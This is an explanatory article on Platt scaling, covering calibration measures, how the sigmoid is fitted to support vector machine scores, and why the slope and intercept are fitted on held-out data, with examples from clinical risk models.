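# Platt scaling: turning classifier scores into calibrated confidence with held-out data

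## Confidence scores and what it means for them to be calibrated

Platt scaling turns a classifier's raw output into a probability. A classifier is a program that learns from examples with known answers to sort cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Most classifiers give each case a score, and in this example a higher score means that the email looks more like spam. Often the score is not a probability, or is an unreliable one. Platt scaling passes it through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a slope and an intercept, and uses the height of the curve as the probability. John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a dividing boundary. It can be used with any classifier that produces a score, and variants are now common in work on neural networks.

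### Scores, logits and the sigmoid

In a two-class problem, one class is called positive and the other negative. The classifier gives each case a score, s, which can be any real number, and a higher score means the case is more likely to be positive. A cut-off on the score is enough for a yes-or-no decision, but the score alone doesn't show how likely the case is to be positive. A score of 3 could mean near certainty in one classifier and a probability only slightly above one half in another.

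The conversion between scores and probabilities uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and like a score, it can be any real number. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns a logit back into its probability.

| Logit | Probability |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
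| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Adding 1 to a logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but it changes the probability less when the probability is already near 0 or 1. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds about 23 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds about 3.

Platt scaling replaces a classifier's score s with p = sigmoid(a·s + b), where a is the slope and b the intercept. If s is already a logit, a slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 turns a logit of 4 into 2, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%, while 50% stays at 50%. A slope of 1 with an intercept of −1 lowers every logit by 1, which takes 50% down to 27%.

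Mapping a score into the range from 0 to 1 does not by itself make it a useful probability. In the lecture slides *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, Flach calls badly calibrated outputs "just scores that happen to be in the [0, 1] range".

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses, a fraction p of the cases given that probability are positive. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system, where about 70% of the patients assigned a 70% chance of a disease should have it. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions and can't be checked on one patient, because whether or not that patient has the disease, the outcome would not show the 70% to be wrong.

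Decades before machine learning existed, weather forecasters were checking their stated probabilities against how often it rained. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reproduces a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were too low. The forecasts between 20% and 29% matched the outcomes well, with rain after 7 of 31, or 23%.

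A reliability diagram is a plot of such a table. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability and draws one point per bin, with the average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed fraction of positives on the vertical axis. Binning is necessary because scores are continuous, so two cases almost never have the same score, and without bins there would be no group in which to compute a fraction. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie near the diagonal. An overconfident classifier gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies warrant, so its points lie below the diagonal on the right of the plot and above it on the left. Silva Filho and colleagues show that plotting a point at the centre of its bin, instead of at the average prediction, can make a perfectly calibrated classifier look wrong by up to half the width of the bin.

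### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. One can compute it for the probability of the positive class or, as is common with neural networks, for the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it picks. For confidence, the observed frequency is the share of picks that are right.

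For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that group is 48/60 = 0.8, which is 0.1 below the confidence. If 24 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 24/40 = 0.6, which equals the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

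ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. If 30 of the 40 cases at 0.6 had been right instead of 24, the classifier would be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and ECE would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With all 100 of those cases in a single bin, average confidence would be 0.78, accuracy would be 78/100, and ECE would be zero.

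Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because each holds few cases. In a bin of 16 cases with a true frequency of 0.8, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 0.1, and since ECE ignores the sign of a gap, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, using 200 cases and 15 bins per run and confidences modelled on those of a real image classifier. The measured error was systematically well above zero. A further simulation showed that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 cases, and that with fewer than 500, a test reliably detects only miscalibration above 10%. Many medical data sets are small by comparison.

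*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the test set size, so eight times as many cases warrant twice as many bins. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, without assumptions about how the true frequency varies with the stated probability, no estimator of ECE (they use the version with squared gaps) can be guaranteed accurate, however large the sample. They propose a substitute that doesn't use bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus probability) by that of its neighbour in the list, and averages the products. The chance errors of two neighbours are independent, so they average out, whereas a miscalibration that both share does not.

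The choice of calibration measure can change which correction method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of correcting the confidences of ten image classifiers. Choosing the method by standard binned ECE gave the same result as choosing it by their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three of the classifiers.

### Log loss and the Brier score

ECE has another weakness that more data does not fix. It can rank a model that cannot tell cases apart above one that classifies every case correctly. Flach gives an example with 30 cases, 20 of them positive. A model that gives every case a 2/3 probability of being positive has an ECE of zero. A model that always gives the true class a probability of 0.9 is right on all 30 cases but has an ECE of 0.1.

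Log loss avoids this. It is the average of −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred), and lower is better. In Flach's example, it is 0.64 for the constant model and 0.11 for the other. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Neither measure needs bins, because each case contributes its own loss.

Both also have the property that makes them suitable for fitting probabilities. Take a group of cases in which a fraction p are positive, and suppose the classifier states the probability q for all of them. The expected log loss is

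L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its derivative with respect to q is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p)/(q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive, so the loss falls when q is below p and rises when q is above p. The minimum is therefore at q = p, the true frequency. For the Brier score, the derivative is 2(q − p), which gives the same minimum. Statisticians call measures with this property strictly proper. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because when p is above one half, a forecaster minimises it by stating 1.

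For the 60 cases at confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, the average log loss is 0.545 at q = 0.9, 0.500 at q = 0.8 and 0.526 at q = 0.7. The Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.16 when q moves from 0.9 to 0.8. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. A probability of 0.999 for the wrong class gives a log loss of 6.9, and a probability of 1 gives an infinite log loss, whereas the Brier score for a single case never exceeds 1.

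Of that 0.545, 0.500 would remain even if the classifier chose the best single probability for the group. This part is the refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases with different outcomes. The rest, about 0.04, is the calibration loss. The total alone does not show this split. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that a model with a lower Brier score than another may still be worse calibrated if it is much better at separating the classes.

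### Discrimination

How well the scores separate the classes is a matter of discrimination, the ranking of positive cases above negative ones. Its usual measure is the c statistic, or area under the ROC curve (AUC): the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The word has other uses. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, reserve it for the quality of yes-or-no decisions at a cut-off and treat the AUC as a measure of ranking.)

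The c statistic, also called the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery.

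*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk tested on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

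Platt scaling with a positive slope is an increasing transformation, so it preserves the order of the cases and leaves the c statistic unchanged. It also leaves the refinement loss unchanged, because cases that shared a score still share a probability. Any improvement in expected log loss therefore comes from better calibration.

### Training data and held-out data

All these measures need cases with known outcomes. Training data are the cases used to fit the classifier, and held-out data are labelled cases that played no part in the fitting. Classifiers usually do better on their training data than on new cases, and the size of the difference is called the generalisation gap. The strict definition, as in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), compares the error on the training sample with the error over the whole population that the cases come from. Nobody can observe the population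 error directly, so researchers usually estimate the gap by subtracting the training error from the error on a held-out test set. This estimate is noisy because the test set is finite.

The gap arises because a learning algorithm searches many candidate classifiers for one that does well on the training sample. If somebody fixed a classifier before drawing any data, its error on a sample would be a fair estimate of its error in general.

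A classifier can be well calibrated on its training data but poorly calibrated on new data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 10,000 images of cars and trucks and measured ECE on the training images and on new ones during training. Early on, both were below 0.05, even though the network misclassified more than 20% of the new images. By the end, ECE was close to zero on the training images but had risen almost to the error rate on new images, where most confidences were in the top bin.

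The classifier has already ranked the cases before Platt scaling is applied, so the slope and intercept determine only how large the confidence should be. Fitting them requires labelled cases. The training data are the easiest to use because they already have labels, but scikit-learn's guide recommends using data independent of the training set.

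## How Platt scaling works, on the support vector machines it was made for

### The score of a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. An SVM can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. Each case gets a score s proportional to its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The predicted class depends only on the sign of s. The margins are where s equals 1 or −1.

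Training penalises every case that falls short of the margin on its own side. The penalty, called the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − s) for a positive case and max(0, 1 + s) for a negative one, where s is the score. For a positive case, the penalty is 1.5 at a score of −0.5, 0.6 at a score of 0.4, and 0 at any score of 1 or more. The training algorithm minimises the sum of these penalties plus a term that keeps the gap wide.

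The hinge loss does not reward accurate probabilities in the way that log loss does. Suppose that a group of cases, of which a fraction p are positive, all get the same score s between −1 and 1. Their expected hinge loss is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s.

If p, the fraction of positives in the group, is above one half, the loss falls as the score s rises to 1, then increases beyond 1 because of the negative cases. The best score is therefore 1 whether 60% or 99% of the group are positive.

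In practice, the scores between the margins do carry some information. Rüping points out in *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs* that one function produces all the scores, so the SVM cannot choose the best score for each group separately. This helps much less beyond the margins, where cases add nothing to the training loss and so training doesn't push them into any particular order. Rüping illustrates this with a single feature x, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in the negative class and 2 in the positive class. If the classes are equally common, the true log odds are 2x − 2, so a case is 88% likely to be positive at x = 2 and 98% likely at x = 3. Rüping trained an SVM and a kernel logistic regression, which uses kernels like an SVM but fits the probability directly. Both placed the boundary at x = 1, but the SVM's scores levelled off at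 about 1 and −1, while the logistic regression's output kept changing with x.

### Why a sigmoid

In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999), Platt left the SVM as it was and added a step after training. He could have switched to kernel logistic regression or a similar method, but he kept the SVM because it predicts faster. Its score is a weighted sum over only the support vectors, the training cases that lie on a margin or fall short of it. A kernel method trained on likelihood typically keeps every training case in the sum, which makes each prediction slower.

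Hastie and Tibshirani had already tried such a step, fitting a normal curve to the scores of each class, with the same variance for both. By Bayes' rule this also gives a sigmoid, but the variance alone sets its slope, and they placed its midpoint at s = 0. A more flexible version gives each class its own variance. The log odds then contain a term in s², so their graph is a parabola, and past its turning point a higher score gives a lower probability of being positive. The scores Platt examined were also far from normally distributed.

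Platt saw that the density of the scores in each class looked exponential between the margins, a detail that the blog post *svm probabilities* (2013) also picks out. Suppose that the density of positive cases at score s is c₊·exp(αs), rising toward the positive margin, and that of negative cases is c₋·exp(−βs), falling in the same direction. If a share π of all cases is positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with score s is positive:

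p/(1 − p) = [π c₊ / ((1 − π) c₋)] · exp((α + β)s).

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (α + β)s + ln[π c₊ / ((1 − π) c₋)],

which is the a·s + b of Platt scaling, with a = α + β and the last term as b. (Platt's own form is 1/(1 + exp(As + B)), so A = −a and B = −b.)

For example, take α = 1.5, β = 1 and equal constants c₊ and c₋. If the classes are equally common, b is 0, and a case on the positive margin has a sigmoid(2.5), or 92%, probability of being positive. If there are three times as many negatives as positives, b is −ln 3, or about −1.1, and the probability at the same score is 80%. The slope is the same in both cases because it depends only on how fast the densities rise and fall.

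Platt used the derivation only to choose the form of the curve. He fitted a and b directly to labelled cases, without estimating α, β or the constants. This is safer than estimating the densities first, because the sigmoid can fit well even where the densities are only roughly exponential. Fitting directly also makes Platt scaling ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only input, as Silva Filho and colleagues note.

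### What the fit optimises

The fit needs a set of cases with scores s₁, s₂, … and known outcomes y₁, y₂, …, coded 1 for positive and 0 for negative. For any a and b, case i gets the probability pᵢ = sigmoid(a·sᵢ + b). The fit chooses the a and b that minimise the total log loss,

F(a, b) = −Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

(Dividing by the number of cases would give the average log loss, which has its minimum at the same place.) The derivative of one case's loss with respect to its logit a·sᵢ + b is simply pᵢ − yᵢ. The chain rule then gives the two slopes of F:

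∂F/∂b = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) and ∂F/∂a = Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ).

At the minimum, both derivatives of the loss are zero, so the residuals yᵢ − pᵢ sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the scores. The first condition means that the average predicted probability equals the share of positives in the data. The second keeps the curve from being too steep. If it were, the residuals would be negative on average for high scores and positive on average for low scores, so the weighted sum would be negative, and a smaller slope would reduce the loss.

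Neither condition guarantees calibration at every score. Suppose there are ten cases at each of the scores −1, 0 and 1, of which 1, 8 and 9 are positive, respectively. The best fit is a ≈ 2.4 and b ≈ 0.76.

| Score | Share of positives | Fitted probability | Residual per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 16% | −0.06 |
| 0 | 80% | 68% | +0.12 |
| 1 | 90% | 96% | −0.06 |

The residuals sum to zero. Their products with the scores also sum to zero, because the middle row's score is 0 and the outer rows' products cancel. Still, the probability at score 0 is 12 percentage points too low. No choice of a and b can remove all such errors, because the log odds in the data do not lie on a straight line.

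### Softened targets

With 0 and 1 as the outcomes, F has no minimum when the scores separate the classes completely. Suppose all 8 positives have a score of 1 and all 18 negatives a score of −1. Every increase in the slope then brings the probabilities closer to 1 and 0 and lowers the log loss. The curve approaches a step, and the first new case on the wrong side of it gets a very large log loss.

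Platt avoided this by replacing the outcomes with slightly less extreme targets. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives in the data used for the fit, the targets are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a positive case and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2) for a negative one.

Eight positives give a target of 9/10 = 0.9, and 18 negatives give a target of 1/20 = 0.05. In the separated example, the fit now has a finite solution that matches these targets, with a probability of 90% at score 1 and 5% at score −1.

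The formulas come from Bayes' rule. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes them as the result of a uniform prior over the labels of new, out-of-sample cases. Suppose that a new case resembles the 8 positives, and that before seeing them we considered every probability of a positive label equally likely. After 8 positives in 8 cases, the expected probability that the next one is positive is 9/10. The correction shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 positives the target is 0.999.

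With softened targets, the residuals that sum to zero are t − p instead of y − p, so the average probability no longer exactly matches the share of positives. In the example, the targets sum to 8 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.05 = 8.1, compared with 8 actual positives. In general, the sum changes by N₋/(N₋ + 2) − N₊/(N₊ + 2), which is always less than one case.

### Finding the minimum

F has two unknowns and no closed-form solution, so software approaches the minimum in steps. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that F is convex, which means that it has no false minima where a search could get stuck. Their proof uses the matrix of second derivatives,

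H = [ Σ sᵢ²wᵢ  Σ sᵢwᵢ ; Σ sᵢwᵢ  Σ wᵢ ], with wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The diagonal entries are positive or zero, and by the Cauchy inequality so is the determinant. The determinant is zero only if all the scores are equal, and in that case the data contain no information about the slope.

Newton's method uses H to choose each step. It replaces F near the current a and b by a quadratic surface with the same slopes and curvature, and jumps to the bottom of that surface. If g is the vector of the two slopes, the jump δ solves H·δ = −g. Lin and colleagues start from a = 0 and b = ln((N₊ + 1)/(N₋ + 1)), which gives every case the same probability, close to the share of positives. The separated example then needs four steps:

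| Step | a | b | Probability at s = 1 | Probability at s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.75 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 1.95 | −0.04 | 87% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.41 | −0.24 | 90% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 2.55 | −0.36 | 90% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 2.57 | −0.37 | 90% | 5.0% |

A full step can overshoot when the quadratic surface is a poor match for F. Lin and colleagues therefore accept a step only if F falls by enough, and otherwise halve it and try again. They also add 10⁻¹² to the diagonal of H so that the equations have a solution even if all the scores are equal. With these safeguards, they proved that the search always reaches the minimum.

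The pseudocode in Platt's chapter was not guaranteed to converge. It used the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which adds an adjustable number λ to the diagonal of its curvature matrix. A small λ gives nearly a Newton step, and a large one gives a short step downhill. Platt divided λ by ten after each successful step and multiplied it by ten after each failed one. The known convergence proofs don't cover such a simple rule. The code also computed the objective wrongly. The loop that adds up the log loss never updated the target variable, so it used the last value from an earlier part of the program for every case.

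Rounding caused further trouble. When a probability is very close to 1, a computer stores it as exactly 1, and 1 − p comes out as 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Platt's code assumed that log(0) returns −200. Lin and colleagues removed the subtraction by rewriting the loss in terms of the logit z = a·s + b:

(1 − t)z + ln(1 + exp(−z)) if z ≥ 0, and −tz + ln(1 + exp(z)) if z < 0.

Both expressions equal the original loss, but neither contains 1 − p, and the exponential never exceeds 1, so it cannot overflow.

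To compare the two algorithms, Lin and colleagues first corrected the error in Platt's objective. They then trained SVMs with 110 combinations of settings on each of two data sets and fitted a sigmoid to each SVM's scores. On the sonar data, the methods reached the same objective, 107.78, in 5.8 and 5.6 steps on average. On two classes of the shuttle data, Platt's algorithm averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and a final objective of 158.62, while theirs had no overflow errors and averaged 157.83. The average objectives differ by only half a percent, but Platt's algorithm did not return a decent solution in some of the fits. The new code has been part of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM package, since version 2.6.

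### Which scores to fit on

Fitting the curve to an SVM's scores on its own training data gives a bad result even with a perfect optimiser, because those scores are unrepresentative of its scores on new data. Training stops pushing a case outward once it reaches the margin, so many support vectors end up with a score of exactly 1 or −1. Platt pointed out that new cases are unlikely to cluster at these values.

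In the extreme case, an SVM with a very flexible kernel can put every training case exactly on the margin for its class. With 50 positives at 1 and 50 negatives at −1, the softened targets are 51/52 and 1/52, and the fitted slope is ln 51, or about 3.9. A new case with a score of 0.5 would then get a probability of 88%, although the data used for the fit contain no scores near 0.5. That figure results from the training procedure and is almost no evidence of how often such cases are positive. scikit-learn's guide describes the same bias for classifiers in general, where a curve fitted to training scores gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

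The most thorough remedy Platt considered is leave-one-out estimation, which removes one case, trains the SVM on the rest, scores the removed case, and repeats this for every case. With 5,000 cases, this would take 5,000 trainings. Some of them are unnecessary, because an SVM's solution depends only on its support vectors. Removing any other case does not move the boundary, so that case's training score already equals its leave-one-out score. The bias in training scores therefore comes from the support vectors, and the larger their share of the cases, the more of the scores can be biased.

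A remedy that takes less computation is to train the SVM on 70% of the data and fit a and b on its scores for the other 30%. The SVM is trained only once and the scores aren't biased by training, but the SVM has less data to learn from. On a small data set, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the benefit of calibration.

Cross-fitting avoids most of this loss. Platt split the data into three parts and scored each part with an SVM trained on the other two. This gave every case a held-out score, and he fitted a and b to all of these scores. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) used the same scheme for boosted decision trees, so that both the classifier and the sigmoid could learn from all the data.

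### Keeping the fold models or retraining

Cross-fitting doesn't determine which classifier should score new cases. One option is to discard the three SVMs, train a new one on all the data, and apply the pooled a and b to its scores. This assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same thing in all four SVMs, which is plausible but not exact, because each SVM's scores are in units of its own margin, whose width changes with the training data. The final SVM also has 50% more training cases than each of the others, so it may separate the classes slightly better than the SVMs used to fit a and b.

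The other option is to keep the three SVMs and fit a separate sigmoid to each one's scores on the third of the data it was not trained on. The result for a new case is the average of the three probabilities. Differences in scale between the SVMs' scores do no harm, because each sigmoid is applied only to the SVM whose scores it was fitted to. With 3,000 cases, each SVM would be trained on 2,000 cases and each sigmoid fitted to 1,000 scores, whereas retraining would give one SVM trained on all 3,000 cases and one sigmoid fitted to 3,000 scores.

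scikit-learn offers both, and keeping the fold models is its default. According to its guide, averaging several models should give good calibration and slightly better accuracy than a single one, while the retrained model is smaller and predicts faster. The guide also credits retraining with a shorter fitting time, although the procedure still trains the fold models to get held-out scores before it discards them.

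Rare classes can cause two problems when the fold models are kept and their probabilities averaged. If a training part contains no case of a class, the model trained on it gives that class a probability of 0 for every new case, which lowers the average. If the held-out part contains no case of the class, the sigmoid for that class is fitted to negatives only. Splitting each class evenly among the parts prevents both problems, provided the class has at least as many cases as there are parts.

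### How well it works on support vector machines

Platt compared an SVM plus sigmoid with a kernel method trained directly on a penalised likelihood, using three data sets typical of data mining. The two methods produced probabilities of comparable quality, and neither was consistently better. The SVM kept the advantage of needing only its support vectors for each prediction.

Adding the sigmoid often reduced classification errors too, because it can move the cut-off even though it keeps the cases in the same order. An SVM switches its prediction at s = 0, whereas the probability passes one half at s = −b/a, and Platt reported a cut-off of −0.17. When the SVM's boundary is slightly misplaced, the intercept b corrects it.

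Rüping later tested a wider range of methods on 11 data sets with between 106 and 10,000 cases, including medical, insurance and direct-mail data. The baseline was kernel logistic regression. Besides Platt scaling, the methods for SVM scores included counting positives in 10 or 50 bins, a sigmoid with fixed instead of fitted parameters, and a curve built from the beta distribution. Rüping's own, deliberately simple method draws a straight line between the margins and, beyond each margin, uses the share of positives observed there. The table shows the Brier score, averaged over the data sets, for SVMs with straight boundaries (linear kernel) and flexible ones (radial kernel). Lower scores are better.

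| Method | Linear kernel | Radial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Platt scaling | 0.091 | 0.077 |
| Beta curve, two-class version | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| Straight line between the margins | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Sigmoid with fixed numbers | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| 10 bins | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| 50 bins | 0.130 | 0.111 |

With both kernels, Platt scaling had the best average among the methods for SVM scores. The fixed sigmoid did worse with both, so fitting the sigmoid's two numbers to data helped. Binning with fifty bins did worst, which is unsurprising because the smallest data set has 106 cases, about two per bin.

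Rüping concluded that the straight line performs comparably to the more complicated methods. This is nearly true for a linear kernel, because a sigmoid with a slope of 2 is almost straight between −1 and 1. At s = 0.5, the sigmoid gives 73% and the line gives 75%. However, Platt scaling had significantly better log loss than the line on 4 of the 11 data sets with the linear kernel and on 5 with the radial kernel, and significantly worse log loss on one data set with each kernel.

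With the radial kernel, kernel logistic regression was significantly better than Platt scaling on 6 of the 11 data sets and worse on none. Some of this gap probably arises because an SVM ignores most training cases beyond its margins, so the sigmoid has to extrapolate there from scores that carry little information. Rüping cites a result by Bartlett and Tewari that a classifier cannot estimate probabilities in a region where it ignores most of its training cases. Rüping also chose the settings of all the classifiers for accuracy, not for the quality of their probabilities, so the gap might be different with other settings.

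Results on individual data sets can be worse than these averages. On one test set in *Tutorial on Implied Posterior Probability for SVMs* (2019), the probabilities from Platt scaling differed from the observed frequencies by 0.102 on average. The frequencies were estimated with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. An alternative that combines 201 SVMs reduced the average difference to 0.065, but required training 200 more SVMs. Chance accounts for part of both figures because the frequencies were estimated from the same test cases.

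## Why refitting on training data fails, shown on clinical risk models

An SVM's training scores are a poor guide to its scores on new cases because many of them lie exactly on a margin. Logistic regression has no margins, yet fitting a and b on its training data is useless too, and a short proof explains why. The model is common in medicine, where doctors want to estimate the probability of an outcome such as a stroke from features like age and blood pressure. With Q features, a patient's score is

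s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βQxQ,

and the probability is sigmoid(s). The score is therefore already a logit, and Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = 0 leaves every probability as it is. Standard training chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to βQ that minimise the total log loss on the training data. Platt scaling minimises the same loss, but it can change only a and b.

### Why the refit returns a slope of 1

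As in Platt's fit, the derivative of one patient's loss with respect to the logit is p − y. At the minimum, the derivatives of the total loss with respect to the intercept and every coefficient are zero:

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 and Σ xᵢⱼ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 for each feature j.

A refit of a and b on the same patients must satisfy Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 and Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, where pᵢ is now sigmoid(a·sᵢ + b). At a = 1 and b = 0 the probabilities are the model's own, so their errors already sum to zero. Writing out the score gives

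Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = β₀ Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) + β₁ Σ xᵢ₁(pᵢ − yᵢ) + … + βQ Σ xᵢQ(pᵢ − yᵢ).

The model's fitting equations make every sum on the right zero, so the left side is zero too. The loss is convex in a and b. Unless all the scores are equal, it has a single minimum, so the refit returns exactly a = 1 and b = 0.

Multiplying the score by a and adding b gives another weighted sum of the same features, with coefficients aβ₁, aβ₂ and so on. Training has already minimized the loss over all such sums, so no choice of a and b can lower the training loss.

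The proof doesn't depend on how well the model works. A model whose features are 30 columns of random numbers has a training slope of 1 but is useless for new patients. Platt's softened targets move the slope slightly below 1, but that shift comes from the class counts, not from evidence about new cases.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, trained a logistic regression with four features on 96 patients with pesticide poisoning to predict whether symptoms would ease within 48 hours. On those 96 patients, the calibration slope was 1.00 and the intercept was 0.00. The paper presents these values as a sign of excellent calibration, but the fitting equations guarantee them on the training data. On 42 held-out patients, the slope was 0.547.

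### Ridge penalties and separated classes

A ridge penalty is a common way to limit overfitting. It adds (λ/2)·Σ βⱼ² to the total log loss, so that large coefficients cost something, and usually leaves the intercept free. The equation for feature j becomes

Σ xᵢⱼ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = −λβⱼ.

Substituting this into Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ), the derivative of the log loss with respect to a, gives −λ Σ βⱼ² at a = 1 and b = 0. This is negative, so a larger slope would lower the training loss. Because b = 0 is still the best intercept for a = 1 and the loss is convex, the minimum must lie at a slope above 1. Refitting on the training data therefore scales the scores back up and counteracts the penalty.

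When the model has one feature, refitting on the training data removes the penalty's effect entirely. Suppose 50 patients have a risk factor (x = 1) and 50 don't (x = −1), and the outcome occurs in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Unpenalised training gives a coefficient of ln 4, or 1.39, and probabilities of 80% and 20%. A ridge penalty with λ = 7 reduces the coefficient to about 1.0 and gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Refitting on the same patients gives a slope of 1.39, which restores the 80% and 20%. With several features, refitting can't fully restore the unpenalised model, because ridge also changes the coefficients relative to one another.

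In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic models with and without a ridge penalty to 1,492 patients, 80 of whom had had a stroke. They estimated that the calibration slope on new patients would be 0.802 without the penalty and 1.013 with it. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.796 and 0.794. Because the ridge model's slope was close to 1, its scores were already about the right size, and refitting on the training data would have enlarged them.

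Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, interpret a slope above 1 on new data as a sign that the penalty was too strong. They trace part of the problem to ten-fold cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ, which tests each penalty on models fitted to 90% of the data. Smaller training sets need stronger penalties, so the chosen λ tends to be too large for the final model, which is fitted to all the data. On training data, every positive λ gives a slope above 1, even when the penalty is too weak.

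The refit fails when the scores separate the training classes. As with separated SVM scores, the loss then keeps falling as the slope grows, so no finite slope minimizes the loss. Softened targets keep the slope finite, but its value then depends on the class counts.

Without a penalty, the model's coefficients have no finite solution in this situation. Strong features bring a model close to this situation even when the classes overlap a little. Liang and colleagues simulated unpenalised models with ten features, using the number of patients that a standard sample-size formula recommends. With an outcome rate of 5% and an AUC of 0.90, that was 652 patients. In about half of the fits, at least one patient had a logit above 12 or below −12, which puts the predicted probability within 0.00001 of 0 or 1. This almost never happened at an AUC of 0.80 or below.

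### Why held-out data work

Suppose that training is finished and the classifier is a fixed function f, which turns a patient's features x into a score. For n held-out patients, the average log loss after scaling is

L̂(a, b) = (1/n) Σ loss(a·f(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ).

If the held-out patients come from the same population as future patients, each pair of score f(xᵢ) and outcome yᵢ has the same distribution as a future pair. For every a and b, the expected value of the average held-out loss therefore equals the expected loss on a future patient, however badly the classifier overfits. Minimising the held-out loss thus estimates the a and b that minimise the expected loss on future patients.

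Refitting on training data fails because f depends on the training outcomes. If one training patient's outcome changed from 0 to 1, the coefficients would shift and that patient's score would rise. A training patient's score therefore partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict, unlike a future patient's score.

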